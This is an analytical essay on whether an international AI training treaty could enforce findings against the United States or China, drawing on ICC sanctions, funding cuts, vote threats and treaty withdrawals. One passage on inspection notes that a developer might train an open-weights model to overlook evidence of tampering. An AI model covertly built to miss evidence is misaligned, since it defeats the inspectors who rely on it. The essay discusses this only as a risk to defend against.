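Two theories of treaty compliance give different advice for an AI agreement. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments generally intend to keep their treaties because they negotiated the terms to suit their interests. They attributed most violations to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skill to comply, or the time that economic and social change takes. They therefore considered sanctions expensive and mostly irrelevant, and argued that a treaty body should manage compliance by making conduct visible, clarifying the rules, offering help and pressing governments to explain themselves.

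George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that compliance is often high because treaties ask for little. They called a treaty deep if it makes governments depart far from what they would otherwise do. The deeper the treaty, the more a government can gain by cheating, and the larger the penalty has to be. In its simplest form, a penalty deters cheating only if

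p × L > G

where G is the gain from cheating, L is the loss from the penalty, and p is the chance that the cheater actually suffers it. If a government expected to gain $10 billion from a secret training run and thought there was an even chance of being punished, the penalty would have to cost it more than $20 billion. A veto over penalties brings p close to zero, however good the inspectors are.

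The ozone case fits Chayes and Chayes best, because Russia lacked money and responded to help and a timetable, though Downs and his co-authors could point to the export restrictions and the funds Russia might have lost. The steel case of 2003 fits their enforcement theory, and so does the South China Sea, where China had much to lose by complying and faced no penalty for refusing. Chagos fits neither theory well. Britain understood what the court wanted and was able to comply, and nobody had threatened sanctions. Its government acted mainly because it feared that further legal defeats would endanger the base.

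A strict limit on frontier AI training would require a very large change from current practice. Under the MIRI draft, companies would have to stop training models of a size that they already build, and each government would have to trust that its rival had stopped too. Cheating could bring a lasting military advantage, which is hard to value in dollars and harder to match with a penalty. A limit set above anything companies planned to train would probably achieve near-perfect compliance, but only because companies wouldn't have to change their plans.

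Management would still be useful for smaller breaches. A government might miss a cluster of chips because its new licensing office was understaffed, or it might misunderstand how to count several runs on one model. Technical help and a deadline would be a sensible response to either, but a poor one to a deliberate run far above the limit. Extra time would be especially dangerous there because a state could complete a forbidden model during a single grace period, whereas Russia's late CFC production added to the damage gradually. An AI body could give a state months to dismantle an illegal cluster but require it to switch the chips off at once.

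### Why compliance rates can mislead

Counting how often great powers obeyed adverse rulings would not settle the argument between the two theories, because the disputes that reach a ruling are not a random sample. Suppose a great power has 100 disputes and would obey an adverse ruling in 80 of them. If it settles 70 of those 80 early and the other 30 disputes all end in adverse rulings, it will have obeyed ten rulings out of 30, or 33 per cent.

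The bias can also go the other way and make a power look more compliant than it is. A court can usually hear a case only if both states consent, and great powers often refuse where the stakes are high. The United States hasn't joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea, so nobody can bring a case like the Philippines' against it. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. If 15 of the 20 disputes in which the power would refuse to obey never reach a court, the record will contain ten cases of compliance out of 15, or 67 per cent. The power is equally willing to obey in both examples.

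The cases here are even less representative, because people remember them for being dramatic or for supporting an argument. They can disprove the claim that great powers never comply, but they can't show how often an AI power would. Other bodies' records also look better partly because the United States and China keep disputes over vital interests away from international courts. A binding AI agreement would require both countries to accept a body's authority in advance over work they consider vital, so the body would have to decide those disputes. Its record would probably look worse than the WTO's, even if its procedures were just as good.

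## Sanctions, funding cuts and pressure against the body and its members

A great power that rejects a finding can also punish the officials who made it, stop paying its share of the body's budget, or threaten member governments over their votes. Most of the evidence concerns the United States, because it has done all three openly.

### American sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people accused of war crimes, genocide and similar offences. The United States, Russia and China are not among its 125 member states, but the court can prosecute their citizens for crimes on a member's territory. An ICC arrest warrant accuses a person rather than finding a state noncompliant, but the American response to the court is the best-documented case of a great power attacking an international body's staff.

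The first sanctions, in 2020, targeted the court's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and one of her aides over an investigation into alleged war crimes by American troops in Afghanistan, according to van den Berg and Deutsch in *International Criminal Court prepares for possible US sanctions*. President Biden lifted them in April 2021. Five months later, Bensouda's successor, Karim Khan, gave the American part of the investigation lower priority, citing limited resources. The sanctions may not have influenced his decision, but other governments could easily conclude that they had worked.

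In November 2024 the ICC issued warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. The second Trump administration began a new round of sanctions three months later. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* is the main source for the dates, and WTOP News' *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (2026) is the source for those in August 2026.

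| Date | Target of US sanctions |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Karim Khan, the prosecutor |
| June 2025 | Four judges |
| August 2025 | Two judges and two deputy prosecutors |
| December 2025 | Two judges |
| August 2026 | The court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer |
| 9 October 2026 | The court itself |

By August 2026 the sanctions list included nine of the court's 18 judges. A listing freezes a person's assets in the United States and forbids Americans to do business with them. In practice, its effects extend well beyond the United States, because European banks that handle dollars need American banks to process those payments. A foreign company can be liable for sending a forbidden payment through a US bank, and the US government can list any company that gives a sanctioned person material support. Many companies therefore drop customers they could legally keep.

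British banks blocked Khan's accounts. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost her credit cards, and an e-book she had bought disappeared from her device, according to The Independent's *Cut off by their banks and even iced out by Alexa*.

The court's work also suffered. ABC News' *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* reported that within about three months of Khan's listing, six senior officials had left over worries about sanctions and some non-governmental organisations had stopped cooperating. A lawyer for an American prosecutor at the court said the investigation in Sudan had stopped. Her client was suing for protection from the sanctions, so she had reason to stress the damage.

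The judges did not visibly change their rulings. On 15 December 2025 they rejected an Israeli attempt to stop the Gaza investigation. Three days later the United States sanctioned two of them, citing their votes with the majority as a reason, according to Common Dreams' *ICC Slams New US Sanctions on Judges as 'Flagrant Attack'*.

When the United States imposed sanctions on the whole court in October 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was "crippling its ability to operate" (Outlook India's *US Imposes Sanctions On ICC* (2026)). The Treasury eased the effect with temporary permissions, one of which lets Americans continue most routine dealings with the court, including salaries, rent and members' contributions, until 7 April 2027. The State Department said it might adjust that date depending on whether the court's members made "meaningful progress" on American concerns.

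US sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC) give Washington a way to bargain with the court's 125 member governments at once. US officials reportedly want the court to drop its case against Israeli leaders and its members to exempt the Trump administration from prosecution (Common Dreams' *Human Rights Groups Demand EU Protect ICC From ‘Financial Strangulation’ by Trump*). Three ICC judges sued over the sanctions in June (The Express Tribune's *US sanctions ICC president, senior lawyer*), and four human rights groups followed in August (Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026)).

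### Russia's prosecution of the same judges

Russia opened criminal cases against Khan and several judges in March 2023, days after the court issued a warrant for President Putin. In December 2025 a Moscow court convicted Khan and eight judges in their absence and sentenced them to up to 15 years in prison.

A Russian prison sentence is harsher on paper than a credit card cancelled because of US sanctions, but Russia can enforce it only if the judges travel to Russia or to a country that would hand them over. A Dutch bank has no reason to close a judge's account because of a verdict in Moscow. Russia is the only country besides the United States to have sanctioned Akane, according to *US imposes new sanctions on ICC president, senior lawyer* (Shelton, 2026).

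If China were accused, it would have less power over banks than the United States would, because most international payments don't depend on Chinese banks. It could still threaten companies that sell in its market or rely on its factories.

### The removal of José Bustani

A great power can also work within the organisation to remove an official. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the OPCW, the chemical-weapons body. Its members re-elected him unanimously in 2000 for a term running until 2005. In early 2002 the United States accused him of mismanagement and demanded that he resign. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent his inspectors there and complicated American plans for a war. The US government denied this.

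On 22 April 2002 the members voted to dismiss him by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions did not count toward the required two-thirds majority, so 48 of the roughly 145 members were enough to dismiss him.

In July 2003 the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies, ruled Bustani's dismissal unlawful. It held that members could not remove an organisation's head at will, because that would destroy the office's independence. It awarded him his salary for the rest of his term and €50,000 in damages. But the OPCW had to pay the award, and a successor had already been in the job for a year, so the ruling had almost no effect on the United States.

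An AI agreement could improve on this by requiring an independent tribunal to confirm the misconduct before a dismissal takes effect. The head of the secretariat would then stay in office while the board considered a report on a major AI power.

### Withheld contributions

In October 2011 the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. US laws from the early 1990s banned funding for any UN agency that did so. The United States immediately stopped paying its share, 22 per cent of the budget, and UNESCO froze hiring and cut programmes. Palestine was still a member when the United States rejoined in 2023 and agreed to pay off more than $600 million in arrears.

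The shortfall at the UN itself is much larger. The United States paid nothing towards the UN's regular budget for 2025. In early February 2026, UN officials said it owed $2.19 billion for the regular budget and about $2.4 billion for peacekeeping. It paid only about $160 million later that month. The regular budget for 2026 cut about 2,900 posts, roughly a fifth of the total. American arrears were one cause, along with late payments by other members and the UN's own efforts to save money. China has usually paid in full, though sometimes only in the last months of the year.

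The IAEA similarly depends on funding from the United States and, increasingly, China. It bases members' shares of its regular budget on the UN scale. China's share on that scale was about 15 per cent until it rose in 2025, so China probably now pays close to a fifth of the agency's regular budget.

A rough calculation indicates how a similar cut would affect an AI inspectorate. Suppose the inspectorate uses the UN scale and has a budget of $200 million, about what the IAEA's regular budget provides for safeguards. Suppose also that it spends 70 per cent of this, or $140 million, on staff and the rest on buildings, equipment and contracts that it can't quickly cancel.

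| Who stops paying | Lost income | Cut in staff spending |
|---|---|---|
| China | $40 million | 29% |
| United States | $44 million | 31% |
| Both | $84 million | 60% |

If the inspectorate had 150 inspectors and spread the cuts evenly, it would lose 47 of them when the United States stopped paying. A reserve or extra money from other members could postpone the cuts, but the inspectorate would still lose a larger share of its staff than of its income, because so many of its other costs are fixed.

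Members of the UN and the IAEA normally lose their vote only when they owe two full years of contributions. If an AI body copied that rule, the United States could withhold almost $88 million and still vote on its own case.

A funding cut would probably be too slow to stop a case already under way. It would do more damage to later cases, because the body would have fewer inspectors to find a breach.

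### The threats before the 2025 shipping vote

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, spent several years negotiating rules that would charge heavily polluting ships a fee. Sixty-three states supported the draft, 16 opposed it and 24 abstained before members met in October 2025 to adopt it (Ships & Ports' *U.S. Threatens Tariffs to Torpedo IMO's Net-Zero Shipping Deal*).

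The United States had warned in August that it would "not hesitate to retaliate" against supporters. A week before the expected vote, it published a list of possible penalties, including visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions on officials. Friedman, Bearak and Smialek, in *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*, interviewed nine diplomats involved in the talks. The diplomats said American officials had told an Asian ambassador that his country's sailors would no longer be allowed ashore in US ports, and Caribbean diplomats that they might be barred from the United States.

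European negotiators reported similar treatment. *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* (Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues, 2025) quotes an official who described threats that relatives would lose their visas. The US government strongly denied making personal threats but acknowledged derailing the deal. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said he had spoken with officials in about 20 countries.

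On 17 October Saudi Arabia proposed postponing the decision for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to S&P Global. Some governments that had supported the framework in April voted for the delay (Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025)).

The threats probably do not fully explain the vote. Oil exporters had their own reasons to oppose the fee, and The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO* (2026) notes that even Greece, Cyprus and Malta had threatened to break with the European Union's position. But a few frightened governments could have decided the outcome, because the motion would have failed in a tie if four of the 57 had voted no instead. Even then, the fee might have been defeated later, because adoption required two-thirds of the votes cast.

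The postponement has lasted longer than a year. In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to abandon the framework. Members kept it under consideration at a meeting that ended in May, and set up a working group to settle their differences (National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026)). They had planned to resume the adoption session on 4 December, but the IMO gave that day to its regular committee, which ruled out a vote in 2026 (Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026)).

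By 3 December, governments were preparing to reopen the emissions targets and continue negotiating in 2027. This would delay the start of the rules from 2027 to 2029, according to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026), although the committee still had to approve the plan. The United States has therefore kept the fee from taking effect without winning a vote to reject it.

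### Chinese trade measures against Australia

China has more often applied pressure by restricting access to its market. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. A week later the Chinese ambassador suggested in a newspaper interview that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef. In May China suspended imports from four Australian abattoirs and imposed duties of about 80 per cent on barley. It later put duties of up to 218 per cent on wine and informally blocked other goods, including coal.

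The measures cost Australia less than news coverage suggested. In September 2021 its treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, estimated that in the year to June, exports of the targeted goods to China had fallen by about A$5.4 billion, while exports of the same goods to other countries had risen by A$4.4 billion. Coal and barley were fairly easy to sell elsewhere. Wine producers did much worse, because their sales to China fell by more than 90 per cent and they found few new buyers.

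Australia did not withdraw its call for an inquiry, and China removed the barley duties in 2023 and the wine duties in 2024. *Paying a Visit* (2013), by Andreas Fuchs and Nils-Hendrik Klann, also found a temporary effect. During Hu Jintao's time in power, countries' exports to China fell after their leaders received the Dalai Lama, but the effect disappeared in the second year after a meeting.

Trade figures can't show whether China discouraged other governments from making similar demands. A small country that sells most of its exports to China could not adjust as easily as Australia did, and its government might keep quiet after seeing what happened to Australian winemakers.

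### Would the hostility have come anyway?

Some governments attack bodies they already disliked, and a finding only gives them the occasion. The United States was hostile to the ICC long before the Netanyahu warrant. In August 2002, a month after the court began work, Congress passed a law against it that authorised the president to use any necessary means to free Americans the court detained. But the court's warrants and rulings still influenced when the United States imposed sanctions and whom it targeted. The sanctions are clearly retaliation, since the United States sanctioned two judges three days after a vote and wants the court to drop specific cases.

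The Trump administration cut money for a wide range of international organisations, most of which had made no ruling against the United States, so the recent UN arrears are a poor example of retaliation for a finding. UNESCO's loss of American funding in 2011 was different because US law tied it to one decision.

Bustani had not found the United States in noncompliance either. If his account is right, the United States was trying to prevent inspections that might have produced an inconvenient result.

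China's motives in the Australian case were mixed. It had begun its barley investigation in November 2018, well before the pandemic, and was already angry that Australia had excluded the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network. In November 2020 the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances, and the call for a Covid inquiry was only one of them.

An AI inspectorate could therefore lose US funding without accusing the United States of anything. Leniency toward a major AI power would do little to protect the inspectorate's staff, since some of the hostility would not depend on what they found. Sanctions on named officials are a more direct consequence of making a finding.

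### Threats beforehand and punishment afterwards

Threats do not always change votes. UNESCO's members knew about the American funding laws when they admitted Palestine. In December 2017 President Trump threatened to cut aid to governments that voted for a UN General Assembly resolution criticising his recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. The resolution passed by 128 votes to 9, with 35 abstentions.

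The threats over shipping were probably more effective than those over Jerusalem because they were more specific. A country with many sailors or a large merchant fleet could estimate what port restrictions would cost, and individual negotiators had reason to fear for their own visas. The motion to postpone also let a government give in without rejecting the framework. The Jerusalem resolution did not require anyone to pay a fee, and its supporters had some protection because they were part of a large majority.

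Threats before a vote probably endanger a finding more than sanctions afterward. The shipping framework may have failed because a handful of governments changed sides, while almost two years of sanctions on ICC staff have not led the judges to withdraw the warrants for the Israeli leaders. The test with the IAEA Board's current members indicated that a single changed vote could prevent a finding against the United States.

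Lists of sanctions and trade bans understate the pressure, because they mostly record threats that failed. If a threat keeps the board from voting or the head of the secretariat from sending the report, the accused state has no one to punish, and the threat may leave no record.

Punishment still matters because it makes the next threat easier to believe. An official who drafts a report about an American company in 2027 will know that Prost lost the use of her bank cards after she was sanctioned.

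### When the accused supplies the inspectors' technology

ICC staff said in May 2025 that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, which forced him to move to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft did not respond to a request for comment at the time, ABC News reported. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later said that the company's actions "did not in any way involve the cessation of services to the ICC". The company also said that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection.

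These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Microsoft could have kept serving the court after Khan lost his account. The dispute is over who cut him off, which the public evidence does not settle. Either way, the court took the risk seriously. In 2026 it moved from Microsoft products to a German software provider, according to three staff members quoted in Arab News' *The Netherlands is bracing for potentially devastating US sanctions against the ICC*.

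An AI inspectorate would find such a move harder because it would need secure storage for the logs it collected and chips to check them, perhaps by repeating small parts of a training run. It might also use AI models to search millions of records for signs of tampering. American companies design most of the leading chips and run the largest cloud services, so an investigation of an American company might depend on that company or its close business partners.

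In October 2026, the United States let American companies keep providing the ICC with cloud services, cybersecurity and office software, with no stated end date. But National Law Review notes that this permission did not cover exports controlled by other US laws. Those laws apply to many advanced AI chips, so an inspectorate under similar terms could keep its email but might not be able to replace a broken computing cluster.

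The evidence could depend on companies in the accused state. Confidential computing produces signed records that usually rely on digital certificates from the chip's maker. If an American chipmaker stopped providing certificates or security updates, inspectors might not be able to confirm new records from data centres in China as well as the United States.

A company can also withdraw inspectors' access to an AI model that runs on its servers, or replace the model with a weaker version. Inspectors could avoid this by running a model with public weights on their own machines, but its developer might have trained it to overlook certain evidence. The inspectorate could reduce that risk by giving the same records to American and Chinese models and having people examine anything on which the models gave different answers.

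It would not be very expensive for the body to own some hardware. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100 chips, a cluster of 500 chips would cost roughly $16 million, or 8 per cent of the $200 million budget in the earlier example. Electricity, staff and replacement parts would add to that. The cluster would be too small to repeat a frontier training run, but the body could use it to analyse records and check samples of a company's work without asking the accused state's permission.

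### What could protect the body

The ICC has prepared for sanctions by paying salaries several months in advance. This helps staff only if they can still use their bank accounts, and it can make it harder for them to borrow. Heubl and Schreiber's *Der lange Arm des Donald Trump* describes an investigator who had worked at the court for almost 18 years. Her Dutch bank refused her a €5,000 loan because it could no longer see a regular monthly income.

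An AI body could ask each member to pay a year ahead. With the budget above, a reserve of $44 million would replace one year of American contributions, but the body should not hold it in dollars or at a bank that depends on American banks. In December 2026, Amnesty International and the International Federation for Human Rights proposed that the ICC open an account directly with the European Central Bank, whose statute allows it to deal with international organisations.

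Members would also need to let the body keep its reserve. The UN has to credit unspent budget money to its members, including money it never received because some members had not paid. Secretary-General António Guterres complained about this rule in January 2026.

The ICC has switched to insurers and other financial providers that have no presence in the United States. Such companies are harder to find for banking than for office software. A 1996 European Union law, the blocking statute, forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions and lets them claim damages. The statute did little to keep large European companies in Iran after the United States restored sanctions in 2018, because they had too much to lose in the American market.

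Social Europe's *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump* argues that the law would work better for the court, since a local caterer or electricity company has little American business to lose. This is plausible for caterers but less so for banks. It is also unclear whether the law would protect the court itself, because the court is an international body rather than a European one.

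The EU has been cautious about testing the law. On 20 October its foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said that Europe would have only "one chance" to use it, and she wanted further consultations first (UNN's *Kallas paused the confrontation with Trump over U.S. sanctions* (2026)). An AI inspectorate would be safer if its host country adopted such protections before any dispute began.

A secret ballot makes threats less useful, because the accused state can't check whether a government voted as it promised. The same applies to a panel of experts that issues unsigned rulings without revealing how its members voted. But a government that votes in secret avoids questions from its own parliament, and an accused power could still punish the whole body.

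The shipping vote suggests another safeguard. An AI agreement could require a decision within, say, 30 days of the secretariat's report and allow postponement only by a two-thirds majority. A frightened government would then have to take a position on the breach itself, and the accused state would have less time to pressure that government.

**Immunities.** The United States never joined the ICC, so it had not promised the court's members that it wouldn't sanction the judges. The United States and China would both be members of an AI agreement, and could promise in it not to sanction staff for their official work. Sanctions lists are public, so proving that a government had broken this promise would not require an inspection.

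The promise would be more useful if both countries also wrote it into their own laws. An inspector sanctioned by the United States could then ask an American judge to take her off the list, although Congress could later repeal the protection. An inspector punished by China would be much less likely to win in a Chinese court.

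## Whether a finding drives a great power out

A power that rejects a finding can also leave the body that made it. Leaving an AI agreement could be more dangerous than staying and defying the finding, because inspectors would lose access and the other major power would have less reason to respect its own limits. But the evidence doesn't suggest that findings drive powerful states out so regularly that drafters must choose between judging them and keeping them as members. States have mostly left over policies they disliked, and some of the exits most closely tied to a ruling came before the ruling.

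### Leaving before the ruling

The Kyoto Protocol required Canada's greenhouse gas emissions to average 6 per cent below the 1990 level from 2008 to 2012. In 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave, saying that staying would cost about C$14 billion. The protocol required a year's notice, so the exit took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the period ended. The enforcement branch could not judge whether a country had met its target until the period was over, and it never ruled on Canada's.

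A finding of noncompliance under the Kyoto Protocol would have done Canada little harm. Canada would have had to make up its excess emissions, plus 30 per cent, in a second commitment period that it had already declined to join. It left the protocol mainly because it didn't want to pay for compliance, and no other government punished it for leaving.

The United States withdrew from part of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the same way. In November 1984 the court decided that it could hear Nicaragua's case over American support for the contras. The US government stopped taking part in the case in January 1985, and in October it ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. Nicaragua had filed the case before that withdrawal, so the court could still rule, and it ruled against the United States in June 1986. Since then, other countries have needed a specific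 treaty or US consent to sue the United States there.

On 12 March 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's Board had demanded a special inspection but had not yet found the country in noncompliance. In June, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. A year later the Board cut off most technical aid, and North Korea left the agency within three days. In January 2003 it declared itself out of the NPT, claiming that only one day of its 1993 notice remained. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a study of how states might relax or leave an AI agreement, the United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate.

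### Leaving after losing

In March 2014 the International Court of Justice rejected Japan's claim that its whaling in the Antarctic was for scientific research. Japan cancelled its next hunt there, then resumed in late 2015 under a new research plan with a smaller quota. It stayed in the International Whaling Commission throughout. In September 2018 the commission's members voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling. Japan announced its exit that December and left the following June.

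*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) attributes Japan's exit to the commission's ban on commercial whaling and many failed attempts to negotiate a change. That explanation fits the timing better than the court judgment does. After leaving, Japan stopped whaling in the Antarctic, the subject of the court case, and began commercial whaling in its own waters.

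The clearest exit by a great power after a ruling was only partial. In March 2004 the same court held that American authorities had failed to tell 51 Mexicans on death row that they could contact their consulate. In February 2005 President Bush told state courts to review the cases, as the judgment required, though the Supreme Court later ruled that he could not compel them to. About a week after his order, the United States left the protocol that had allowed Mexico to sue, but it stayed in the consular treaty itself. An accused AI power might also prefer to keep the agreement and drop only the part that lets others judge it. Drafters could prevent this by putting the judging procedure in the main text, so that a state would have to leave the whole agreement to escape it.

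Russia joined the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, in 1996. Over the next 26 years the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it more than 2,000 times. Russia often paid the compensation and often ignored demands to change its laws or conduct, but it stayed in the council until after it invaded Ukraine. The council suspended Russia the day after the invasion began. On 15 March 2022, with expulsion close, Russia gave notice that it was leaving, and the council expelled it the next day. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe a similar sequence in West Africa, where Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left a regional organisation to save face after it suspended them.

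Russia's long stay is good evidence that a great power can tolerate many adverse rulings. But Russia could easily satisfy or ignore most of them, and none threatened anything as valuable as a lead in AI.

### The 66 withdrawals of 2026

No finding prompted the largest recent set of exits. On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), the memorandum published in the Federal Register, gives the same reason for leaving all of them, that belonging to or supporting them is contrary to American interests, and mentions no adverse ruling. According to ASIL, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the bodies redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or at odds with American interests, sovereignty or priorities. The list does not include the IAEA, the OPCW or the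 WTO, all of which can make findings against their members.

The order was also narrower than its list of 66 bodies makes it seem. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count the United States as a member of about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful of those are on the list. Some other bodies on the list, such as the UN University, have no member states, so the United States cannot formally leave them. For UN bodies, the memorandum defines withdrawal as ceasing to take part in them or fund them, as far as the law permits. The 66 bodies together received less than 3 per cent of what the United States gave international organisations in 2023, according to a review by Brett Schaefer cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Selective Exit From Global Groups Is Tamer Than Feared* (2026).

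The most important treaty on the list is the UN's 1992 climate convention. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 27 February 2026, and its exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). In mid-November the exit was still due in 2027 (EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026)). No country has left the convention before. Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg (2026), in *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty*, call it a legal grey area whether a president acting alone can withdraw from a treaty that the Senate approved. They also note that the United States had skipped the annual emissions inventory that the convention requires. This breach was easy to prove, but the convention has no compliance body that could have ruled on it.

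In September the United States also left GRECO, a Council of Europe group that monitors whether its members meet anti-corruption standards. Only Russia and Belarus had left it before. ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026) linked the decision to the administration's general complaints about international organisations, not to any report on the United States.

### How often states leave

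Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas collected 488 cases since 1914 in which a state left an international organisation or its fellow members suspended it. The data cover 198 countries and 534 organisations. About 80 per cent of the cases, 387 up to 2022, were withdrawals, or three or four a year worldwide. About half the states that withdrew later rejoined. The United States has left UNESCO twice and rejoined it twice, and its third exit is due to take effect on 31 December 2026.

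They find that a state is more likely to leave when its preferred policies have moved away from those of the other members. Declining powers are also more likely to leave, because they expect their bargaining position to get worse. If this holds for AI, a country losing its lead might threaten to leave while other members still took the threat seriously.

The study found no systematic link between an organisation's enforcement powers and withdrawals. This counts against the idea that strong bodies drive members away, but it doesn't settle the question. The study compares organisations, so it can't show whether a particular state became more likely to leave after losing a case. Governments may also avoid joining strong bodies, and strong bodies may avoid using their powers against members that might leave.

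The data could also miss quiet exits from obscure organisations, because von Borzyskowski and Vabulas relied mainly on news reports. They counted only organisations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, so they would not count an AI agreement between the United States and China alone. They find that nationalism has no consistent effect on withdrawal, but the political scientist Seung-Whan Choi argued in 2022 that it is an important cause.

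American exits look more common when counted more broadly. The *ExitUS Dataset* lists more than 160 occasions since 1945 when the United States withdrew its support from an international agreement or organisation. These withdrawals were not confined to recent years, to periods of relative American decline or to presidents who preferred to act alone.

When a powerful state leaves an international organisation, others are more likely to follow. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more countries had left by the end of 2017. The organisation survived, as most do after withdrawals. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, doubt that there is a general link between withdrawals and an organisation's collapse, because an organisation can usually function without any one member.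 An AI agreement, however, would need both the United States and China.

### The cheapest of three options

The earlier formula for deterring cheating assumed that the state remained in the agreement. A simple model can add the option of leaving. Suppose that an accused state compares three costs:

- F, the cost of complying with the finding
- D, the cost of defying it while remaining a member
- B + X, the cost of leaving, where B is the value of the lost benefits of membership and X is any further penalty for going

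The state picks whichever is smallest. The units are arbitrary, and only the comparison matters.

| Situation | Comply (F) | Stay and defy (D) | Leave (B + X) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak penalties | 40 | 15 | 50 + 10 = 60 | Stay and defy |
| Strong penalties | 40 | 75 | 50 + 10 = 60 | Comply |
| Strong penalties, costlier compliance | 70 | 75 | 50 + 10 = 60 | Leave |

In the first situation, the penalty for defiance is only 15, and the state has no reason to leave. This matches China's behaviour after the South China Sea ruling. Raising the penalty to 35 would change nothing, because complying would still be worse for the state than defying. At 75, the state complies.

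The same penalty of 75 drives the state out when F, its loss from complying, is 70 instead of 40. A strong penalty deters open defiance, but the state then complies or leaves depending on whether F is smaller than B + X, its loss from leaving. To avoid an exit in the third situation, the body could reduce the penalty to below 60, but it would then have a member that openly broke the rules. It might do better to lower F, for example by letting the accused state keep using its chips for permitted work once it had stopped the forbidden run.

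A finding could also make leaving more damaging. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) argues that states that leave an international organisation lose reputation and cooperation, because leaving looks like going back on a commitment. These losses are part of X in the model. X varies a lot. Canada lost very little by leaving the Kyoto Protocol, while North Korea has been under UN sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006 and has kept its weapons.

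A state's willingness to stay in an agreement can also change with its government. Canada joined the Kyoto Protocol under one party and left under another. A finding that one US president would accept might lead the next to withdraw, even if the penalties stayed the same.

### Using the threat to bargain

The model treats the costs as fixed, but a state can threaten to leave in order to change them. The Universal Postal Union, a UN agency, sets the rates that postal services pay each other for delivering mail from abroad. The United States complained that these rates made it too cheap to send small packages from China. In October 2018 it gave a year's notice that it would leave. In September 2019 the members agreed to let countries that receive a lot of mail set their own rates, starting with the United States in July 2020. The United States then cancelled its withdrawal.

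Most threats to leave never lead to an exit. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas put the share at about 90 per cent by some calculations. A threat can work without being carried out, as this one did, so low exit rates can hide successful pressure.

An accused AI power could similarly threaten to leave unless the board withdrew its finding. The postal union could satisfy the United States by changing a price, and the other members could accept the result. An AI body has less to offer, because if it raised the training limit for the United States, it would have to raise it for China too, and the agreement would no longer prevent the development it was meant to stop. The body could more safely concede on the schedule for dismantling a cluster, or on how inspectors treat sensitive sites.

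The members would also have to judge whether the threat to leave was serious. In the third situation above, leaving would hurt the state less than complying, so it would probably leave. In the second, it would be bluffing, and a concession would reward the bluff. An accused government has a strong incentive to exaggerate how much compliance would hurt it, so that the second situation looks like the third.

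### Withdrawal clauses in AI proposals

Article XV of the MIRI draft treaty lets a member leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Because each state decides for itself, a government could easily claim that an adverse finding was such an event. It would have to give 12 months' notice. Scher and colleagues cite the same wording in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires 90 days' notice.

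During those 12 months, the departing state must remove all its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment from its territory or permanently disable them. It must also help the other members certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. After it leaves, the other members may still take protective actions against it under Article XII. Scher and colleagues say these demands go beyond anything they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

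In the model, the clause makes X so large that leaving lawfully would almost never be the best option. But a government that had decided to build a forbidden system would gain nothing by giving up its chips first. It would be more likely to leave without notice, or to give notice and keep the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and cite North Korea, which sanctions did not stop. The clause would still help test a government's intent, because inspectors could check from the first month whether it was giving up the chips.

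The draft's consensus rule would also let the United States or China block the transfer of its chips abroad after giving notice of withdrawal. Chips that leave the country must go to "Executive Council-approved control", and the withdrawing country would keep its seat on the council during the notice period, so it could reject every proposed destination. It would still have a duty to destroy the chips itself, but the council could only demand that it do so.

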